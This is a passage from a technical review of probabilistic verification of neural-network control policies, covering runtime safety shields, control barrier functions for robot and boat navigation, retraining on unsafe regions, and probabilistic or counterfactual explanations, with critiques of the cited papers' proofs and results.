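Marabou's check restores soundness. It only needs to cover the regions labeled safe, because a wrong "unsafe" label just causes an unnecessary shield call. Sampling first avoids a lot of verification, since ε-ProVe has already found violations in the other regions and Marabou can skip them.

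On the smaller of the two test tasks, ε-ProVe took four to eight minutes per policy and Marabou took 1.4 to 2.3 hours, on a cluster with 160 processors. Corsi and colleagues don't report how many labels Marabou overturned. When Marabou overturns one, the method discards the whole region, even if only a tiny part is unsafe. Splitting the region again would recover most of it.

However, according to an appendix, Corsi and colleagues typically counted a violation only if the wrong action won by a given margin. A region could therefore pass even though the wrong action wins narrowly on some of its inputs, and the shield would be off there. Counting narrow wins as violations would close this gap.

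### What clustering costs

The smaller task is Particle World, in which an agent moves around a flat arena. Its network has eight inputs, four of which measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction, and two hidden layers of 16 neurons. After the first two steps, the unsafe part of the domain consisted of about 60,000 regions on average. Looking up a state takes at least one comparison per region until one matches, while the network needs only 448 multiplications. Without clustering, the lookup could take up much of the time saved on the shield.

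A merged region contains all the regions that went into it, so clustering can't switch the shield off in an unsafe state, but it can switch it on in safe ones. In the last row of the toy table, using a single box makes the lookup trivial but nearly doubles the area in which the fallback runs. In Particle World, an always-on shield changed between 5.3% and 11% of the actions. The guided shield was active for 29% to 45% of them, so roughly two thirds or more of its calls probably changed nothing. The paper doesn't give the active time before clustering, so it isn't clear how many of those calls the merging caused.

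The clustering may be unnecessary. A program that kept ε-ProVe's decision tree could find the region containing a state with one comparison at each cut on the path from the root, perhaps twenty for each safety property if the tree is fairly balanced. Marabou's corrections would change only the leaf labels.

The logical formula gave no benefit. Checking a state against it was slightly slower than checking the regions directly, and Corsi and colleagues left that step out of their evaluation.

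### How much time the guided shield saves

Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on each task and kept the five best. In Particle World, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, but formal verification found unsafe inputs for each. In a second table, their collision rates are 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and zero with the shield always on.

The robot network in the other task, Mapless Navigation, has nine inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and is smaller than the one in the earlier experiments. The next table gives the slowdown relative to running the policy without a shield.

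| Task | Guided shield active | Slowdown, shield always on | Slowdown, guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World, policy 1 | 28.6% | 40.0× | 14.1× |
| Particle World, policy 2 | 32.4% | 32.5× | 13.1× |
| Particle World, policy 3 | 44.5% | 36.3× | 21.5× |
| Particle World, policy 4 | 37.6% | 31.1× | 13.2× |
| Particle World, policy 5 | 33.8% | 35.5× | 13.9× |
| Mapless Navigation, policy 1 | 61.7% | 4.8× | 3.6× |
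| Mapless Navigation, policy 2 | 53.1% | 4.4× | 3.5× |
| Mapless Navigation, policy 3 | 2.1% | 4.5× | 1.8× |
| Mapless Navigation, policy 4 | 1.3% | 4.5× | 1.6× |
| Mapless Navigation, policy 5 | 3.4% | 4.6× | 1.5× |

By these figures, the guided shield saves between 20% and 67% of the running time. The paper lists a 71% saving for the fourth navigation policy, but the slowdowns it reports give 64%. For that policy, the shield is active so rarely that it should add only about 5% to the running time, yet the slowdown is 60%. The lookup probably accounts for most of the difference.

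The policies with the least shield activity are in the navigation task, which is also the only task without a proof. Corsi and colleagues skipped Marabou there to save time and relied on ε-ProVe's labels. The navigation rules also don't rule out every collision, because an obstacle can sit undetected between two lidar beams.

The paper concludes that the method maintains "guaranteed safety throughout the whole input domain". This guarantee can apply only to Particle World, and only if the margin did no harm. The results table for the guided shield doesn't include collision rates, so only the proof supports the claim.

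The proof fits Particle World well. The agent has no momentum, so every collision comes from a single step longer than the distance to the obstacle. A run is therefore safe if every step in it is safe, which isn't true of the toy car. Building the shield requires a model of the environment, and the shield's replacement action is safe but may not be a good way to reach the goal.

### Control barrier functions

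A control barrier function deals with momentum by limiting how fast a system may approach danger. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition. A smooth function h assigns a number to each state x, and the safe set C contains the states where h(x) ≥ 0. The function qualifies if, in every state of C, the system has some admissible action that satisfies

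dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the border, h may fall quickly. At the border h is zero, so it may not fall at all. A system that always takes such an action and starts in C therefore stays in C, a property called forward invariance.

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall and should stay at least 0.2 metres away. If D is its distance from the wall, then h = D − 0.2, and h falls at the robot's speed v. With α(h) equal to h per second, the condition becomes v ≤ D − 0.2. At 1.2 metres, the robot may drive at up to 1 metre per second, and at 0.2 metres it has to stand still. If the policy outputs 1.5 metres per second at 1.2 metres, solving a small optimization problem gives the closest permitted speed, 1 metre per second. For many systems the condition is linear in the action, so a computer can solve this problem in real time.

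The requirement that a suitable action exists is hard to meet. Suppose the robot is heavy and can only brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. At that speed and 1 metre from the wall, h is still 0.8, but the robot will hit the wall whatever it does. The set it can stay in therefore depends on speed as well as distance: D − v²/2 ≥ 0.2.

### From unsafe regions to a corrected action

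In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) build a barrier function from the output of ε-ProVe.

1. During training, record the states in which the agent took an action that led to a collision.
2. Put a box around each of these states and write down, by hand, which actions would be unsafe there.
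3. Use ε-ProVe to find the unsafe regions within each box.
4. Remove the unsafe regions from the box, and take the union of what remains of all the boxes as the safe set C.
5. At runtime, compute h from the robot's position p and the position of the obstacle that its sensors detect: h = ‖p − p_obs‖² − d_safe². The safe distance d_safe is max(σ, ‖p − p_area‖²), where p_area is the centre of an unsafe region and σ is a threshold that reflects the sensors' precision.
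6. Find the smallest change to the policy's forward and turning speeds that satisfies the barrier condition, and pass the result to a low-level controller that drives the motors.

Because the boxes describe sensor readings around the robot, Marzari and colleagues expect the same regions to apply in places the robot has never visited.

### Whether the robot can stay in the safe set

The paper's only proposition is that C is a valid safe set for a barrier function. The proof that each piece of C is compact, meaning closed and bounded, relies on the false claim that removing finitely many closed sets from a compact set leaves a compact set. For example, removing the closed interval [0.4, 0.6] from [0, 1] leaves two pieces that lack the endpoints 0.4 and 0.6, so the result isn't closed. Removing the open interval (0.4, 0.6) does leave a compact set, so the error is easy to fix by enlarging each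 unsafe box slightly and removing the enlarged box without its border.

But compactness doesn't imply that the robot can stay in the set. For the heavy robot, all states with a distance between 0.2 and 10 metres and a speed of at most 2 metres per second form a compact set. A robot at the inner edge moving at 2 metres per second leaves it immediately. The paper doesn't show that a suitable action exists in every state of C, so it doesn't establish forward invariance.

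A simple argument justifies the barrier for one of the two machines in the experiments, a small wheeled robot called the Turtlebot. Its model assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Under that assumption, the robot can always stop in front of a static obstacle, so keeping a fixed distance is a valid barrier. The other machine is a boat with momentum, steered by the thrust of two motors in drifting water. The barrier treats the boat's speed as if it could also change instantly and relies on the low-level controller to catch up, but there is no proof that the controller always can.

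The construction can also mistake unsafe areas for safe ones, because C contains every part of the boxes that ε-ProVe didn't return as unsafe, including undecided pieces and violations that it missed. Marzari and colleagues write that the reverse mistake is acceptable but this one isn't. Building C from the regions labelled safe would avoid most of these errors. C also consists only of neighbourhoods of past collisions, so it leaves out most of the states in which the robot normally drives.

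As printed, the required distance from obstacles under the function h is smallest at the centre of an unsafe region and grows as the robot moves away from the centre. With σ = 0.2 and an obstacle 0.5 away, h is 0.21 at the centre, which counts as safe, and −0.75 one unit from the centre. The formula also does not relate the positions where h ≥ 0 to the sensor readings in C.

Under the printed condition for the Turtlebot, turning also counts as immediately moving the robot away from an obstacle, although in the paper's model turning changes only the robot's heading. The optimization can therefore choose a turn that satisfies the condition while the robot keeps approaching the obstacle. The formula would be correct for a point one unit ahead of the robot.

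The deployed system seems simpler than the formula. In his thesis, Marzari describes a loop that corrects the action when the robot comes within d_safe of an unsafe area or a lidar reading falls below σ. For the real robot, he sets d_safe to 0.15 and σ to 0.2, but the formula requires d_safe to be at least σ. A fixed safe distance probably prevented the collisions.

### The navigation experiments

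The thesis reports fuller results for five training algorithms, with 100 runs per policy type. The algorithms are standard PPO, which here gets no information about collisions; a version of PPO that subtracts a little reward for each collision; a Lagrangian version that trains with a collision limit of zero; SAC; and P3O. With the barrier, the collision rate was zero in every case.

| Training algorithm | Turtlebot: collisions without barrier | Turtlebot: success without / with barrier | Boat: collisions without barrier | Boat: success without / with barrier |
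|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 15.0% | 100% / 100% | 11.2% | 84.2% / 87.0% |
| PPO with penalty | 3.3% | 100% / 100% | 0.007% | 89.7% / 96.7% |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.47% | 99.7% / 100% | 0.001% | 84.0% / 94.0% |
| SAC | 8.1% | 91.9% / 100% | 11.6% | 88.4% / 91.5% |
| P3O | 0.2% | 99.8% / 100% | 4.2% | 91.0% / 95.7% |

A rate of 0.007% can't be a share of 100 runs, so at least some of the collision figures must be shares of something else, such as steps. Episodes continued after a collision, so PPO could collide and still reach every goal.

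The collision-free results are good evidence that the system works in these environments. A hundred independent runs without a collision gives 99.9% confidence that the collision rate is below 6.7%. Pooling all ten sets of runs lowers the limit on the average rate to 0.7%. The barrier also raised the success rate, apparently because its corrections freed robots that had got stuck. For PPO on the boat, though, the gain of 2.8 points is much smaller than the variation in the results.

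Marzari and colleagues used a real Turtlebot to test policies trained with the Lagrangian version. Averaged over ten trajectories, the success rate rose from 72.7% to 100% and the collision rate fell from 24.9% to zero. If a quarter of all runs ended in a collision, there would still be about a 6% chance of ten runs without one.

The 2025 paper compares each policy with and without the barrier, but it doesn't test a barrier that enforces a distance from whatever the lidar detects without using the enumerated regions. Such a barrier might have prevented the same collisions, so the experiments don't show how much the enumeration contributed.

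### What remains of the guarantee at runtime

ε-ProVe's confidence level applies to the map of regions, which it computes once. Looking up a state involves no new random draws, so the probability that the map breaks its limits doesn't grow with the number of lookups.

How useful that is depends on which regions the safety mechanism uses. An unsafe region is guaranteed to be almost entirely unsafe. For the barrier method, which removes unsafe regions, this limits how much safe space is removed by mistake but not the violations left in C, so the running robot gets no probabilistic guarantee of safety. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues list the method as multi-step with a probabilistic guarantee, but that would require forward invariance, which the barrier method's paper doesn't prove.

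A shield that lets the policy act only in the safe regions preserves more of the verification guarantee. With the stated confidence, at most 0.5% of the volume of each region is unsafe, though an engineer still has to test complete runs to get a failure rate. If sound verification then confirms the safe regions, the policy makes no unsafe choice in any of them. Complete runs are then safe as long as a safe action is always available when the shield takes over.

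### Retraining on flagged regions

An engineer can also use regions to improve the policy itself. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) restart some training episodes from areas where the agent previously broke a rule, such as a speed limit, so that it gets more practice there. The program finds these areas during training, without a verifier, by putting a small box around the state just before each violation and merging similar boxes. The share of such restarts shrinks as training continues. Marzari's 2026 thesis gives a fuller account, with results averaged over 50 training runs per method. He reports that retraining reduced violations on all four tasks for PPO and on three for TRPO, a related algorithm. On the fourth, a navigation task, retraining with TRPO led to slightly more violations but also more reward. Regions from ε-ProVe or RF-ProVe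 could also serve as restart areas if the simulator can start from any state in them. Some of those states may be physically impossible, because a box of sensor readings can include combinations that no real scene would produce. The retrained policy is a new network, so the old map of regions no longer applies to it.

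## Using the regions to explain a policy

Each box that a verifier returns reads as an if-then rule. For the toy policy with c = 1.8, one such rule is "if closeness is above 0.9 and speed is above 0.9, the policy accelerates". It has no exceptions, but it covers only half of the unsafe triangle. Lowering both thresholds to 0.8 covers the whole triangle, but then the rule is wrong half the time. Three rules without exceptions cover 75% of it:

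- closeness above 0.85 and speed above 0.95
- closeness above 0.9 and speed above 0.9
- closeness above 0.95 and speed above 0.85

A single slanted condition, "closeness plus speed is above 1.8", replaces all three and is exact.

None of these rules shows why the policy behaves as it does. The policy may accelerate in that corner because training rarely put the car there, or because the reward for arriving quickly outweighed the penalty for a collision. The rule is the same in both cases, so an engineer can't tell from it whether to train the policy more in that corner or change the reward.

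The rules also leave out what happens next. If a car that starts in the triangle crashes on the dry road, the rule doesn't explain the crash, because the car would have hit the obstacle even if it had braked.

### Do fewer rules explain better?

Marzari and colleagues write in the RF-ProVe paper that compact regions are easier to interpret. Their experiments measure the number of regions, coverage, impurity and time, but they did not ask anyone to interpret the regions, so the results are not evidence for that claim.

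The general case for short explanations comes from research on human memory. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) cites classic studies in which people could retain about seven separate items and work with four or five interacting variables. It also cites more recent work by Lage and colleagues and by Narayanan and colleagues, which favours concise explanations of machine learning models. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), the "prevailing consensus" is that smaller sets of features are more informative.

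For Dubins rejoin, RF-ProVe returned 136 rules and ε-ProVe returned 4,929. Both lists far exceed the standard of seven items, and nobody could keep either in mind. At ten seconds per rule, the shorter list takes 23 minutes to read and the longer one almost 14 hours, so an engineer could check the shorter list once.

Shorter rules are also easier to understand. RF-ProVe's trees make at most five cuts, so each of its rules has at most five conditions, which is about as many as people can combine. Twelve levels of cuts give at most 4,096 boxes, and ε-ProVe produced more than that, so some of its boxes must have taken at least 13 cuts. Those boxes can have fewer conditions than cuts, because several cuts can tighten the same condition. A PREMAP region on this task can have six slanted conditions, each a weighted sum of eight inputs. The toy policy's slanted condition is easy to read only because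 it adds two familiar quantities with equal weights.

A short list is also of little use if it describes the policy wrongly. RF-ProVe's shorter list describes the policy at least as accurately as ε-ProVe's. PREMAP's rules have no exceptions but cover less of the set, so a reader has to choose between rules that leave out more of the set and rules that are sometimes wrong.

Explaining one decision only requires a rule that covers the current state, so the number of rules hardly matters. Overlapping boxes can give several such rules. For example, when closeness and speed are both 0.97, all three toy rules apply, each with different thresholds. Disjoint boxes give at most one rule, but its thresholds partly depend on where the search happened to cut. RF-ProVe's boxes miss a tenth of the Dubins set, so no rule explains the decisions there.

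### Which inputs fix a decision

Research on formal explanation makes the same trade between length and certainty for individual decisions. Suppose a policy or classifier κ chooses c on an input v. A set S of input features is sufficient if

κ(x) = c for every x that agrees with v on S.

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. A probabilistic abductive explanation only has to satisfy

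Pr[κ(x) = c | x agrees with v on S] ≥ τ,

for a threshold τ such as 95%, and again no smaller subset of S may do so. Geometrically, S describes a box in which the features in S have fixed values and all others range freely. The threshold τ plays the role of the purity level R.

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a decision tree over three features. On the input (4, 4, 2), the values of features 1 and 3 determine the decision, whatever the value of feature 2. If only feature 3 keeps its value, the decision is still the same for 15 of the 16 combinations of the other two, so with a threshold of τ = 93%, the explanation shrinks from two features to one.

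The toy policy brakes at closeness 0.9 and speed 0.85. The table gives the probability that it still brakes when the remaining inputs vary uniformly.

| Inputs held fixed | Probability of braking |
|---|---|
| closeness and speed | 100% |
| speed | 95% |
| closeness | 90% |
| none | 98% |

Fixing an input can lower the probability. With τ = 97%, a program that starts with both inputs fixed and tries to drop one at a time keeps both, because dropping either one takes the probability below τ. Yet the empty set, which fixes neither input, meets the threshold. The explanation is then that the policy brakes here because it nearly always brakes, which is true but doesn't help someone asking about this state.

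### Why approximate explanations can be harder to find

Tolerating errors can make explanation harder, even though it made verification easier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that finding an exact explanation for a decision tree takes polynomial time, while finding a probabilistic one is NP-hard. Both results concern sets from which nothing can be removed, not the smallest possible set. For exact explanations, adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so an algorithm can find such a set by dropping features one at a time. This method fails for probabilistic explanations, as the toy policy shows.

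For neural networks, finding the smallest exact explanation is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, so it would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP-complete problems instantly. The probabilistic version is hard for NP^PP, a class that combines search with counting, because the program has to find a set of features and count how often the decision changes. Koriche and colleagues add that even approximating the smallest set's size to within a factor of d^(1−a) is NP-hard, where d is the number of features and a is any positive constant.

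Simpler models can avoid this. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes networks that add up a separate function of each input. For these networks, the number of queries needed to find a smallest exact explanation grows only linearly with the number of inputs. The toy policy's decision has this form because it depends only on closeness plus speed.

In practice, explaining a neural network exactly requires running a sound verifier many times, which *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes as computationally demanding for large networks. The sampling test can check a proposed set of features, S, with less computation. A program fixes the features in S, randomly samples the other features 1,379 times, and accepts S if the decision never changes. The usual guarantee then applies to the box that S describes, but the test doesn't find the smallest set.

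### How much shorter the explanations get

Izza and colleagues avoid this hardness by working with simpler classifiers, including decision trees. Their fast method drops features one at a time, as in the toy example, and takes about a hundredth of a second or less per explanation for decision trees. On each dataset, at least 96% of the explanations it found had no smaller subset that met the threshold. The next table gives the average number of features in the smallest explanations, which they computed with a slower solver.

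| Decision tree for | Exact | τ = 95% | τ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| spam filtering | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| chess endgames | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| income prediction | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| letter recognition | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| soybean diseases | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |

Accepting 5% exceptions halves the length of the explanations for the spam filter but barely shortens those for letters or soybeans. An engineer can't know in advance whether accepting exceptions will shorten an explanation, so it makes sense to compute the exact explanation first where that is feasible.

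The same experiments show why a proposed explanation needs a separate test. Anchor, a popular sampling method, had a target of 95%, but on the spam filter, with uniform samples, its explanations averaged 28 features and held for only 65.3% of inputs.

These percentages assume that features are independent and uniformly distributed. A robot's lidar readings are neither, because neighbouring beams usually hit the same wall. A high probability can therefore come mostly from combinations of readings that no real scene would produce.

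A set of features also doesn't show whether each one raises or lowers the output. Koriche and colleagues therefore replace the set with a short weighted sum. In their example, a bank charges an applicant 8% interest, and the explanation is that a low debt ratio takes off 3 points while a short credit history adds 11. They prove that the explanation's error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the sum's average error as a predictor on random inputs. Here k is the number of features in the sum, and σ controls how tightly those inputs cluster around the one being explained. With five features, the factor is about 1.3 at σ = 3 but 32 for uniform inputs (σ = 0), so the guarantee is mainly useful close to the input being explained.

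### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. The toy policy accelerates at closeness 0.95 and speed 0.95, but it would have braked if the speed had been 0.85. That state lies exactly on the border, so if retraining lowered c from 1.8 to 1.79, the policy would accelerate there too. A speed of 0.8 is a more robust counterfactual, because it stays valid until c falls below 1.75.

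Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, study this problem for classifiers. Their example is a loan applicant who improves a credit rating as advised and is rejected anyway, because the bank has retrained its model in the meantime. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any network within a given range of weights would reverse the decision. Their algorithm, APΔS, samples networks instead of inputs:

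1. Change every weight at random by at most 0.0001, and run the changed network on the counterfactual. Repeat this for 1,378 random networks, and reject the counterfactual if any of them reverses the decision.
2. Double the permitted change until at least one sampled network reverses the decision.
3. Narrow down the limit by repeated halving between the last size that passed and the first that failed.

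With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.5% of the networks within the final limit then keep the decision. The paper gives the remaining share as 0.05, but it is 0.005. Strictly, the confidence applies to a single test, so a search with 20 tests needs 1,976 networks per test for 99.9% confidence overall.

The sampled limit can be much larger than a worst-case one, because random changes mostly cancel out. Suppose 100 weights contribute equally to the output and each moves by at most s. In the worst case, the output moves by 100s. If the changes are independent and uniform, the output falls by more than about 15s only 0.5% of the time, so the sampled limit is nearly seven times as large as the worst-case one. But training moves the weights together to reduce the loss, so a retrained network could be one of the rare cases the guarantee doesn't cover.

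Marzari and colleagues trained a network on half of each dataset, generated 50 counterfactuals, and then trained a second network on all the data. They compared APΔS with a method that gives worst-case guarantees.

| Dataset | Weight change covered | Largest change in retraining | Still valid, APΔS / worst-case | Distance from original input, APΔS / worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.27 | 100% / 100% | 0.077 / 0.212 |
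| no2 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 100% / 100% | 0.042 / 0.059 |
| SBA | 0.11 | 0.25 | 100% / 100% | 0.009 / 0.018 |
| Credit | 0.05 | 1.28 | 94% / 100% | 0.028 / 0.031 |

APΔS produces counterfactuals that require 10% to 64% smaller changes. On the Credit data, three of its 50 counterfactuals stopped working after retraining, while all those from the worst-case method survived. Neither guarantee applied to the retrained networks, because retraining moved some weights beyond the range covered, so the high survival rates are evidence about these datasets but don't confirm the theorem.

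Later work on the same problem includes *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) and *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026).

The 2024 experiments by Marzari and colleagues don't include reinforcement learning policies. The test would also work on them, because it only needs to run the network, but a counterfactual about one decision can mislead about the whole episode. At closeness 0.95 and speed 0.8, the toy policy would have braked, but the car would still have hit the obstacle on the dry road.

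### When the exceptions are the dangerous cases

Koriche and colleagues describe an example in which it takes six conditions to guarantee that a loan is approved. Two conditions, on income and debt, predict approval with 2% exceptions. The shorter explanation may be good enough for an applicant who wants to know what mattered.

For a safety-critical policy, the exceptions to a rule may be the only cases that matter. The rule "if speed is below 0.85, the toy policy brakes" holds on 99.85% of its region, so its impurity is 0.15%, within the 0.5% limit, and it passes the sampling test in about 13% of runs. Every exception has a closeness above 0.95. The rule could therefore lead someone to trust the policy at moderate speeds, even though its only failures to brake there occur when the car is about to hit something.

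Exceptions to a warning do less harm. The rule "if closeness and speed are both above 0.895, the policy accelerates" is wrong on 0.45% of its region, but the policy correctly brakes in those states, so a reader who relies on the rule is slightly too cautious.

An engineer should therefore insist on a sound rule when the rule is a reason to trust the policy. In the toy example, lowering the speed threshold from 0.85 to 0.8 removes every exception and reduces the rule's coverage only from 85% to 80% of the square. With more inputs, a sound rule may cover far less than the approximate one. An engineer who keeps the approximate rule can still search its region for violations and include one with the rule, as in "brakes below speed 0.85, but not at closeness 0.99 and speed 0.84".
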